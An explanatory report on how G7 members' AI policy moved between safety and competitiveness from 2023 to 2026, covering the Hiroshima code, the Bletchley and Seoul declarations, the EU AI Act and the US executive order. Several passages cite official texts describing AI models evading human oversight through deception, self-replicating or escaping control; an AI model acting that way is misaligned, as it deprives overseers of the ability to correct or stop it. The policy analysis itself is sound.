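# AI safety and AI competitiveness in G7 policy since 2023: how the members diverged and why

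## What the G7 is and what safety and competitiveness mean in its statements

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal forum where the leaders and ministers of seven wealthy democracies coordinate policy. Its members are the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, and the European Union also takes part. The G7 originally dealt with the economy, but its members now also negotiate statements on war, health, climate and artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023 they have disagreed over whether the AI statements should give priority to preventing harm from AI or to helping their economies build and use it. Much of that disagreement is about single words and clauses in the statements.

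### Members, presidency and negotiation

Six countries held the first summit in 1975, at Rambouillet near Paris, and Canada joined the next year. The president of the European Commission has attended since 1977, according to *The G7* by Japan's Foreign Ministry. In *What Does the G7 Do?*, the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, calls the EU a "nonenumerated" member because it participates fully but does not count towards the seven. The presidents of the Commission and the European Council speak for the EU at summits, and, as European Business Review notes, it never takes a turn in the G7 presidency. Russia belonged from 1998 to 2014, when the group was the G8.

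The G7 has no charter or permanent staff, and according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026), it has no legal existence. Much therefore depends on the presidency, which one member holds for each calendar year: Japan in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025, France in 2026 and the United States in 2027. The presidency hosts the summit, organises the ministerial meetings, invites guests and sets the agenda. France divided its year into seven ministerial tracks, one of them digital, with almost 60 working groups. A government can put AI safety on the agenda when it holds the presidency, but it cannot make the other six members agree.

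Officials do most of the drafting. The leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, prepare the summits, and working groups prepare the ministerial meetings, according to *What is the G7 and how does it operate?* by Germany's development ministry (BMZ). The declaration that digital ministers adopted in Paris on 29 May (G7, 2026) took about three months to prepare. The French government's press kit, *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026), lists four working meetings between 24 February and 27 May, with three extra sessions in between. The agenda allowed ten minutes for adoption, which left ministers little time to redraft the text. Negotiators conventionally put square brackets around wording that someone has not yet accepted. The English PDF of the declaration still has two closing brackets in a paragraph on energy, after "resilience" and "affordable", probably left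 over from the negotiations.

G7 decisions usually need consensus, according to *About G7*, a guide from an archive of G7 and G20 documents. A single member can therefore block a phrase, leaving the others to choose between a weaker sentence and none. The most visible example in May 2026 was energy. *G7 agrees to protect minors online*, from the Brussels news agency Agence Europe, attributes the modest passage on data centres to US reservations. Anne Le Hénanff, France's digital minister, conceded that France had wanted more, but called it a "huge step" that Washington now accepted the need to discuss the subject. The text addressed AI's energy impact only in terms of consumption, according to Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). US objections thus weakened the passage but did not keep the topic out.

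### Why governments fight over texts that bind no one

No court can enforce a G7 statement. According to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven*, the decisions still carry considerable political weight because other countries and international organisations look to them. An older EUbusiness guide to the G8 called them politically "very binding", on the grounds that leaders make them in person and in public. That seems too strong, since leaders can lose elections and their successors made no such promise. Governments have more practical reasons for spending three months on the wording.

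A sentence in a G7 statement can give officials a mandate. In May 2026 the ministers wrote that they would start discussions on making AI risk assessments easier to compare. Civil servants could then plan meetings on this and invite outside experts without asking for new permission. The ministers met again in October to follow up. Occasionally a mandate grows into an institution. For example, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, began as a G7 initiative.

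Companies also read the texts for hints about future rules. The French law firm DDG told business readers in *Artificial intelligence, digital economy and security* (2025) that a G7 declaration from Montréal was not binding but formed part of a "structured normative dynamic". Participation in the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary programme for AI developers, is easier to measure. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that 31 organisations had published answers under its revised reporting framework by October 2026, up from 19 in the first round in April 2025. The number of Japanese companies among them stayed at seven, so the programme's influence on firms is limited even in Japan, which started it.

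Finally, agreed language can serve as a template for domestic rules. At the May meeting, Japan offered other members its guideline on how government offices should buy and use generative AI as a model, according to the Digital Agency of Japan's *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2026). In its press kit, the French government argued that the EU's binding AI law should have influence beyond Europe, so that nobody gains an advantage from laxer rules. A government that dislikes such rules will try to keep out of the agreed text any phrases that foreign regulators or its own critics could later cite against it.

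### Four kinds of document

G7 texts vary widely in how much agreement they reflect. A *leaders' statement* has the most authority. It is issued on behalf of all the heads of government and typically opens "We, the Leaders of the G7", as in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), which Egypt, Kenya and South Korea also supported as guests. Summits used to end with one long communiqué covering everything, but according to CFR, neither the 2025 nor the 2026 summit produced one. Leaders issued separate statements instead; Euronews (2026) counted nine at Evian in June 2026. Separate statements make it easier to agree on some subjects and leave out a disputed one.

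A *ministerial declaration* also needs every member's agreement, but ministers adopt it, and it usually covers one field in more detail. Ministerial declarations and leaders' statements are both joint statements, but some documents from ministerial meetings are not. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications marked some papers as presidency documents, meaning that they belong to the host, in its summary of the May 2026 results, *Ｇ７デジタル・技術大臣会合について* (2026).

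In a *chair's statement*, the host describes a discussion in its own name, and the other members do not have to approve each sentence. France issued one on 20 October 2026 about the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. According to the statement, which 春夏冬 reported from the Japanese translation, members "were able to consider" several ways to coordinate better, including a dedicated high-level group. They did not decide to create the group. A chair's text is often a fallback. Euronews described Canada's 2025 "chair's summary" as a substitute after President Trump left the summit early. The G7 Research Group, which tracks the summits from the University of Toronto, counts eight agreed statements from the same meeting, so the summary replaced only the general communiqué.

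An *open declaration* has no fixed membership, and anyone who supports the text can sign it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six governments, ten companies and a few civil society groups. Canada and France are the only G7 members among them, though the list remains open. The same day, the foreign ministers of all seven countries began a two-day meeting in Paris, and they agreed on a text, the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers Meeting in Paris* (2026). Although both titles include "joint declaration", only the second document is a G7 position.

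### Safety, competitiveness and the words around them

*AI safety* means preventing serious harm from AI systems. It covers misuse by people, unintended behaviour by the system, and loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop the system. *AI security* means protecting AI systems from attack and protecting states from attacks that use AI. The two overlap when, for example, a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a pathogen. Theft of a company's model is mainly a security problem, while a model that wipes a hospital's records by mistake is only a safety problem. Governments often use "security" for the narrower agenda. For instance, the G7's national cybersecurity agencies issued their own statement two days before the May declaration, and the summary by ANSSI (2026), the French agency, is about cyber threats, IT systems and critical infrastructure.

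*Trustworthiness* is a vaguer term, meaning that people have good reason to rely on a system, whether because it is safe, accurate, fair or respectful of privacy. In the May declaration, the ministers called for "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI" without defining any of the three adjectives. An EU official can take the phrase to mean legal duties, while an American official can take it to mean good commercial practice.

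On the economic side, *innovation* is the creation of new products and methods, though in diplomatic prose "pro-innovation" usually also suggests light regulation. *Competitiveness* is a country's ability to win a larger share of AI development, investment or use, and competitiveness policy includes lighter rules, subsidies and support for adoption. *Adoption* is the use of AI by businesses and public bodies, as distinct from building it. *Digital sovereignty* is a state's ability to obtain and run important technology without depending on a foreign government or company. In heise online's *European Digital Summit*, Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, described its core as having a real choice. These aims can also conflict, as when a German manufacturer subscribes to an American model, which raises adoption without increasing Germany's digital sovereignty.

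Safety and competitiveness conflict when a precaution takes time or money. Suppose one country requires outside testing before a company may release a new model, and the tests take two months. A developer in a country without the rule can sell a similar model in the meantime. This is why France worries about laxer rules abroad. Others would solve the problem by loosening the rules at home. Soon after taking office, Wildberger saw an "urgent need for action" to make data protection and AI regulation friendlier to innovation, according to heise online's *New Digital Minister*.

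Safety and competitiveness are complements when a precaution brings in customers. A small firm cannot test a model itself, so it may hold back until somebody credible has. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, argued in the UK government's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online* that citizens and businesses will see the benefits of AI only if they trust that its developers are acting safely. All seven members endorsed a version of this argument in May, when they called secure and trustworthy AI a foundation for faster innovation and adoption. It is easy to agree on because it places no burden on anyone until someone proposes a particular rule. A precaution can also delay a product and build trust in it at the same time. The developer bears the delay, while much of the gain from trust goes to the firms that buy AI, so a country's view may depend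 on whether it has more developers or more buyers.

### One declaration, two labels

The first AI heading in the declaration of 29 May 2026 is "Promoting Secure AI". The UK government's web page *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026) summarises the same commitments as "AI safety". The declaration itself uses the words "safe" and "safety" only in connection with children online, not in its AI passages.

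| Subject | Read as "security" | Read as "safety" | In the May 2026 text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity weaknesses in AI systems | Included | Included | Yes |
| Use of AI for cyberattacks | Included | Included | Yes |
| Use of AI to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities | Included | Included | Yes |
| Design flaws that cause harm without an attacker | Mostly outside | Included | Yes, in two words |
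| Loss of control | Outside, unless an attacker causes it | Included | No |

The security reading fits most of the passage, though it fits "design flaws" poorly. Those words and the plan to compare methods of risk assessment are reasonable grounds for preferring the safety label. But someone who knew of the G7's commitments on AI safety only from the British page might assume that they covered loss of control, which they did not.

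Some of the difference comes from translation. The French press kit calls the same priority "une IA sûre", and *sûre* can mean safe or secure. The kit also translates "AI Safety Institutes" as institutes for "la sécurité de l'IA". In the Japanese version of the G7 text, the heading uses 安全 (*anzen*), the same word that translates "safer" in the heading about children. Agence Europe's English article, translated from French, uses "safe" where the declaration describes energy supply as "secure".

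Translation cannot explain the British wording, since both labels are in English. Shortly before, the UK government's *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2025) had used another label, listing the AI commitments in the Montréal declaration of December 2025 as "AI for growth". A bullet point on a web page is weak evidence of a government's position, and the British press release of 29 May itself uses "secure" in its notes. The word "security" also does not always signal the narrower agenda. The October meeting covered "AI security" and the protection of young people online, and the chair's statement on AI security mentioned unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control.

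### Three questions to ask of a statement

Montréal's ministers opened the G7 (2025) declaration with "economic competitiveness and prosperity". The order of priorities is less clear in the May 2026 text. Ministers numbered secure AI as priority 1 and adoption by small firms as priority 2, but a later sentence emphasizes adoption in its main clause and mentions security only in a subordinate clause, "while ensuring that AI is secure".

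The verbs in a statement show most of what members commit to do. Governments that "recognize" a risk or "note" a paper commit to nothing further. Under the "Secure AI" heading, the promises about risk are to start discussions on risk assessment and to continue expert talks on detecting AI-generated content. No member promised to test a model or hold one back. Signatories of the open declaration of 9 November, by contrast, committed to ensuring "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" under the oversight of national authorities.

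France, the host, said in its press kit that it was essential for members to acknowledge the use of AI to develop explosives and to spread disinformation, but neither word appears in the May declaration. The declaration also omits loss of control. The press kit mentions that risk only as one that governments had identified at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and leaves it out of the list that France wanted its partners to recognise. France may never have asked for the declaration to include it, so its absence may not be the result of an American veto.

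## 2023 and 2024: the joint statements from Hiroshima to Apulia

In May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out, the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and gave AI part of one paragraph in a long communiqué. They grouped it with quantum computing and "the metaverses" as a field where international rules had not kept up with the technology (G7, 2023). They told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, a working group that would discuss generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) by the end of the year. They suggested that it cover governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use, but did not list weapons or loss of control.

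The leaders' goal at this point was "trustworthy AI", and they recognised that approaches to it "may vary across G7 members". In March 2024 the members' digital ministers reused the sentence almost word for word, but changed the goal to "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". The longer phrase probably came from the United States. The White House had used the same three adjectives in July 2023 to announce voluntary commitments by seven American companies, and President Biden repeated the adjectives in the title of his executive order on AI of 30 October. The G7 published its code of conduct the same day, as VentureBeat reported in *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*. Inflection AI, one of the seven companies, described the code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* as an extension of the White House commitments to the rest of the world.

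The working group took five months. On 7 September the ministers endorsed an OECD review of the risks and opportunities of generative AI, according to a statement in the G7 Research Group's archive. The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that does much of the G7's research. On 30 October the leaders welcomed eleven Guiding Principles and a longer Code of Conduct that explains how to carry them out. The principles are for organisations that develop, deploy or use advanced systems, according to the National Law Review's *G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct* (2023). On 1 December the ministers combined the code with a set of principles for everyone involved in AI and called the result the Comprehensive Policy Framework. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2024), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, describe it as the first policy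 package of its kind from the G7 and "a promising signal of international alignment".

### What the code asks of developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary. Its first and longest action concerns testing, above all before release. Developers should test their systems themselves and also bring in independent outsiders. One suggested method is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The tests should take place in secure environments and at several points in development, and developers should document them and reduce the risks they find. They should pay attention, "as appropriate", to:

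- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which AI could make easier to develop
- offensive cyber capabilities
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- discrimination, breaches of privacy and disinformation
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city or field of activity

Self-replication is the risk in the code that is closest to loss of control. Leaders had not suggested it as a topic in May, but the White House commitments included it. They also listed weapons, cyber capabilities and control of physical systems, in wording very similar to the code's.

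Under the code, developers should watch for misuse, incidents and new weaknesses after release, and deal with them. It suggests prizes or bounties for outsiders who report problems. Developers should also protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run a copy.

Under the code, developers should publish a transparency report with every significant new release, covering safety evaluations, red-teaming results, the system's limits and its effects on society. They should also share information about incidents with governments and each other, publish their risk management policies, and label AI-generated content where this is technically feasible. Other actions have little to do with preventing harm, such as giving priority to systems that help with climate change, health and education. The economic argument was present from the start,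 since the G7 (2023) leaders mentioned the "innovative opportunities" of AI before its risks in their accompanying statement.

The code tells organisations not to build or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but it leaves them to decide what is substantial and sets no level of danger at which they must stop. No regulator enforces it. Jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to implementation, and developers should follow the code while governments work on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. The EU, which was then finishing its binding AI Act, could treat the code as a stopgap, while a government that wanted no such law could treat it as its main instrument. Members promised to develop ways to monitor whether companies followed the code, which later produced the reporting framework.

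### Bletchley: catastrophic harm and a smaller group on testing

Two days after the code appeared, Rishi Sunak's British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU, including all seven G7 members, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

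The governments at Bletchley were much franker about the worst outcomes than the G7 leaders had been in May. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They distinguished deliberate misuse from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means getting a system to pursue what people want from it. They attributed these problems partly to the models' capabilities, which were not fully understood and were therefore hard to predict. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

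The commitments in the Bletchley Declaration, the founding text of the safety summits, were mild. Governments would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop "respective risk-based policies", which they recognised might differ with national circumstances and laws. They also agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, wording that would suit a government that wanted light rules.

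The British hosts got further on the second day with a smaller group. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a chair's statement about a session with ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral AI. Every G7 member took part, but China did not. Governments recognised that they had an "increasing role" in making sure that someone other than the developer tests frontier models before and after release. They planned to share the results with countries where a model would be used. The statement also announced the UK's AI Safety Institute, whose first task was to have its tests ready for the models expected in 2024.

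This went beyond the declaration, which encouraged developers to test but gave governments no comparable role. The text still left each government considerable freedom. Governments would see to testing under their "locally applicable legal frameworks" and invest in it "depending on their circumstances", so a country with no power to demand access to a model did not have to acquire that power.

### Seoul: innovation and inclusivity join safety

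South Korea and the UK hosted the next summit in May 2024, naming it the AI Seoul Summit, without the word "safety". The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' text, which called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Inclusivity meant sharing the benefits of AI more widely, between countries and within them. In an annex, the leaders described safety as "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation", which makes safety partly a means to an economic end.

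The ministers' statement of the following day suggests that safety had not begun to lose ground. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to it, again including all of the G7 but this time without China. Six of its numbered paragraphs are about safety, four about innovation and three about inclusivity. The innovation paragraphs are fairly concrete. Ministers intended to support adoption in manufacturing, logistics and finance, and to give small firms better access to AI resources. The safety paragraphs are more specific than Bletchley's. Ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or by replicating itself without permission. They also acknowledged the need to prevent "misuse or misalignment".

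Those are plain descriptions of loss of control, and every G7 member accepted them. In 2024 the G7 listed more economic aims than before but still included this risk, which the May 2026 declaration omitted.

Ministers also planned to work out thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without further precautions. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Companies, meanwhile, promised to set their own thresholds.

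Sixteen companies did so in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at Seoul by the British and South Korean governments. The text is available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Each company would:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, as appropriate, during training
2. define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless it reduced them
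3. explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds
4. refrain from developing or deploying a model if it could not do so
5. publish all this in a safety framework before the Paris summit

The fourth promise went further than anything the G7 had asked of developers at Hiroshima. But each company chose its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and could withhold commercially sensitive details. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the scientific report for the summit, welcomed the commitments but said they would "obviously" need regulatory measures alongside them (Tech Monitor, 2024).

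Nine of the original sixteen companies were American, one was Canadian (Cohere) and one was French (Mistral AI). The other five came from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. None of the sixteen had its headquarters in Britain, Germany, Italy or Japan, though Google DeepMind is based in London. A common threshold would have constrained mainly American firms, while several G7 members would have been regulating systems they bought from abroad. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

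### Italy's presidency: industry, work and development

The G7's texts turned toward competitiveness in 2024, when Italy held the presidency. Adolfo Urso, Italy's minister for Enterprises and Made in Italy, co-chaired the meeting of industry and digital ministers in March. According to the first sentence of the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), they met to discuss what digital innovation does for "economic growth and industrial competitiveness".

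The ministers used "safe, secure, and trustworthy" more than twenty times, counting the annexes. They applied the phrase widely, including to the development of AI, its use in government, its role in poorer countries and its "adoption" by small firms. The dangers they named were cyber threats, inequality, discrimination, bias, disinformation and harm to privacy or intellectual property. They welcomed the Bletchley summit and its work on advanced AI risks, but did not list weapons or loss of control themselves. They warned about hate speech and disinformation on online platforms, then promised "an appropriate balance" between innovation and guardrails.

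Most of the new work was about getting people to use AI. Ministers ordered a report, due by the end of the year, on what helps or prevents AI adoption by businesses, especially small ones. They planned a toolkit for public bodies and discussed an Italian proposal for an AI Hub for Sustainable Development, with a focus on Africa. The main item on risk was an agreement, in an annex, to find ways to monitor companies that signed up to the Hiroshima code.

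Some ministers regarded adoption and safety as parts of the same policy. François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, repeated at the meeting that building trust was key to getting consumers and businesses to adopt new technology, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne wraps up his participation at G7 meeting* (2024). On that view, a report on small firms is not a retreat from safety, though it does shift attention from the systems frontier developers might release to the products small firms might buy.

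The leaders met in Apulia in June, three weeks after Seoul. Pope Francis came to speak about AI, and in an account of the session with guests, the leaders thanked him for his "unprecedented participation". Their communiqué gives nearly as much space to work as to AI governance. In it, the leaders promised an action plan on AI in the world of work, which should help people retrain and protect workers' rights, and asked their labour ministers to draft it. Trade unions saw this as an opening. In *G7 focuses on threats to peace and security*, TUAC, which represents unions at the OECD, complained that another labour commitment came without any specific action, but said that unions would seek full involvement in the AI plan when labour ministers met in September.

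In the AI section, the leaders included one sentence on small firms, about bolstering "adoption and development". They gave international development its own paragraph, in which they welcomed Italy's decision to create the AI Hub with the UN Development Programme. They dealt with risk briefly, promising to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI, manage risks "including with respect to human rights", and support a framework for responsible military use. They said they would "build on the outcomes" of Seoul, but did not repeat what their ministers had just agreed there about deception and self-replication.

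At Seoul, the leaders had supported "AI safety institutes", but at Apulia they promised closer coordination between their "institutes and offices focused on AI". The new wording could be a weaker version of the old, or it could simply be more accurate, since the EU's AI Office enforced a law and was not just a safety institute. The surrounding text, about a shared understanding of risk management, fits the second explanation better.

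In October the industry and technology ministers met again, in Rome. The title of the G7 (2024) chair's summary lists "industrial competitiveness" ahead of digital innovation. Another meeting that month, in Cernobbio, introduced the tools for public bodies, according to *The G7 Tech and Digital Ministerial Meeting’s Joint Statement* (2024) from Italy's Department for Digital Transformation. Both meetings took place before the US election of 5 November 2024, while Joe Biden was president, so the later change of government in Washington cannot explain how competitiveness became prominent in G7 texts.

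### The Council of Europe's convention and the companies

All these texts were voluntary, but in the same months the G7 members were involved in a treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024. Once in force, it will oblige parties to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The duties cover the whole life of a system, from design to decommissioning, as CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains. For example, parties must assess and reduce risks and give people a way to challenge serious harm. The convention excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security.

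The United States, Canada and Japan helped draft the Council of Europe's AI treaty as observers, alongside the EU and all the Council's member states, according to Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety*. The main dispute was whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States and several other governments wanted it to cover only the state's own use of AI and leave companies to domestic policy, while the European Commission wanted the duties to apply to companies as well.

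The negotiators settled this by giving governments a choice. The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must address the risks, but it must declare whether it will apply the convention's duties to them or take "other appropriate measures". The entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database lists the declarations. Norway will apply the duties to private actors, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. The database lists no such declaration from the United States, the UK, Canada or Japan.

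The EU, the UK and the United States were among the first ten signatories of the Council of Europe's AI convention in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Eunews reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, celebrated by saying "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global". The description was odd, because the United States could sign the treaty without having to copy the AI Act. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025. France, Germany and Italy have not signed individually, but agreements that the EU concludes also bind its member states.

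In October 2026, more than two years after the first signatures, the only AI treaty that G7 members had signed did not yet legally bind any of them. Signatories must also ratify the treaty, and it enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026. The Dutch treaty database still listed no other ratification in October.

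### The network of safety institutes

Work on linking the new safety institutes moved faster. At Seoul, leaders had expressed only a "shared ambition" to develop a network, although Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that they had agreed to launch one. On 20 and 21 November 2024, the Biden administration hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States, which chaired the network. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul text but were members only through the EU.

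The members agreed to cooperate on research, testing methods and guidance. Before the meeting, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had tried out joint testing on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They looked at its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and whether it made things up. The exercise gave them practice in comparing methods but did not test for dangerous capabilities. The network could not demand access to a model or delay its release. It began work two weeks after Donald Trump won the US election, when the government of its largest member had two months left in office.

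### How deep the agreement went

By late 2024 the members had agreed in detail on what could go wrong with AI, but much less on what to do about it. One sign of this is how little people outside the governments and companies could have checked.

| Commitment | Who would act | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency reports for significant new models (Hiroshima code) | Developers | Whether a report exists and what it covers |
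| Outside testing before and after release (Bletchley chair's statement) | Governments and developers | Little, unless they publish the results |
| Safety frameworks before the Paris summit (Seoul) | 16 companies | Whether each company published one on time |
| No model with "intolerable" risks (Seoul) | 16 companies | The threshold, but usually not the internal decision |
| Proposals for thresholds of severe risk (Seoul ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Whether proposals appeared; ministers called them an "ambition" |
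| Report on AI adoption by businesses in 2024 (Italian presidency) | G7 governments | Whether they published it by the end of the year |

Companies made the safety promises that were easiest to check. When governments committed themselves to a clear product and a deadline, it was mostly for adoption or public services. The pilot of the Hiroshima reporting framework, which leaders wanted in time for October 2024, was an exception, but even there governments would only collect answers that companies volunteered. The vague wording on testing in 2023 can fairly be defended on the grounds that governments needed to learn how to test models before they could promise more. The institutes were new, and the ministers at Seoul wrote that they needed more evidence about some risks. This defence is weaker for the missing thresholds, since governments were then asking companies to set them.

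Certain phrases allowed governments with very different laws to sign the same statements. The most explicit is that approaches "may vary", which appears in the Hiroshima communiqué, the March 2024 declaration and the Apulia communiqué. "Risk-based approach", like "trustworthy", covered both the EU's legal duties, which grow stricter with the risk, and voluntary risk management by American companies. "Interoperability" suggested that members would bring their rules closer together, but required only that different rules could function side by side. In the Hiroshima code, "as appropriate" or a similar phrase qualifies the advice to developers more than a dozen times.

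The EU needed such wording to sign a text with the United States while passing a binding law that Washington had no plans to copy. The wording also left members free to change their policies later, because none of the G7 and summit texts obliged them to keep the laws, orders or institutes they had in 2024. A new government could drop these without breaking a commitment to the other six.

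## 2023 and 2024: the first AI laws and orders in each member

While G7 leaders agreed on the Hiroshima code and the Seoul declaration, their governments made quite different rules at home. The EU passed a binding law, President Biden issued an order that any successor could cancel, Canada's government had a bill waiting in parliament, and Britain and Japan relied on guidance. The first open dispute over whether safety rules would hold back industry took place inside Europe in November 2023, a year before Donald Trump's re-election, when France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding rules for the largest AI models out of the EU's law.

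### The AI Act's risk tiers

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the European Parliament and the member governments adopted it in spring 2024. Regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, but the EU chose binding rules. The Act applies directly in every member state, so France, Germany and Italy cannot opt out or write a milder version.

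Under the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a company's duties depend mainly on what its system is for:

- A few uses are illegal, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, or reading employees' emotions for anything but medical or safety reasons.
- High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, exams, border control and the safety parts of products such as medical devices. Suppliers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.
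- Chatbots and deepfakes carry a duty of openness, so that people know they are dealing with a machine or an artificial image.
- Most other systems, such as spam filters, bring no new duties.

Companies that break the bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages, according to the European Commission. The bans were due to start in February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025 and most of the rest in August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the EU has since postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law.

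### Extra duties for the largest models

A language model fits these tiers badly, because the same model can rank job applicants, filter spam and answer questions about chemistry. The EU therefore gave duties to whoever supplies the model, whatever customers later do with it. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, part of its online edition of the Act, every supplier of a general-purpose model must:

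1. document how it trained and tested the model, and show this to regulators on request
2. give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
3. have a policy for complying with copyright law
4. publish a summary of the training data

Suppliers that release a model and its weights openly and free of charge are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains this as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with equivalent impact. Its examples are easier development of chemical or biological weapons and "unintended issues of control" over autonomous models. The second example is close to the language governments used at Bletchley, so loss of control appears in EU law as well as in declarations.

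To identify models that pose systemic risk before anything goes wrong, the EU uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The supplier can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a smaller model, for example because it has very many users, and it can change the threshold as technology changes.

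The supplier must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Article 55 of the Act (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*) also requires it to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. These rules apply to any company that sells a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and in 2024 most of the companies covered were American.

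### The American order

The American measure, Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), started sooner and required less. It covered much of the federal government's AI policy, from skilled immigration to civil rights, but only a short section put direct duties on developers of frontier models.

Those duties concerned "dual-use foundation models", which have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The definition lists as examples help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A Democratic administration had included loss of control in an American legal text seven months before ministers described it at Seoul.

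Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about:

- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it
- who held the model's weights, and how they kept them safe
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done about them

The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until the department set its own criteria. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, because even a small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

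The order gave officials no power to approve, delay or ban a model. Until federal guidance on testing appeared, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on certain dangers, including self-replication, so a company that had done no such tests would have had little to report. The order still went further than the Hiroshima code and the White House's earlier voluntary commitments, because companies were required to answer.

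Commerce sent a mandatory survey to developers on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports on past activity and plans for the next six months (Federal Register, 2024). It had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

### A defence law as the legal basis

Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law for securing military supplies. The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, wrote in *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023) that he likely relied on the part of the Act that lets the government compel companies to provide information.

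In its legal case for the Federal Register rule, the department argued that makers of aircraft, missiles and security software would need advanced models, so the government had to know whether American companies were building any and whether those models were reliable. It also pointed out that the 1950 law links the international competitiveness of American industry to national defence. The only binding federal duty on frontier developers therefore rested partly on a competitiveness argument.

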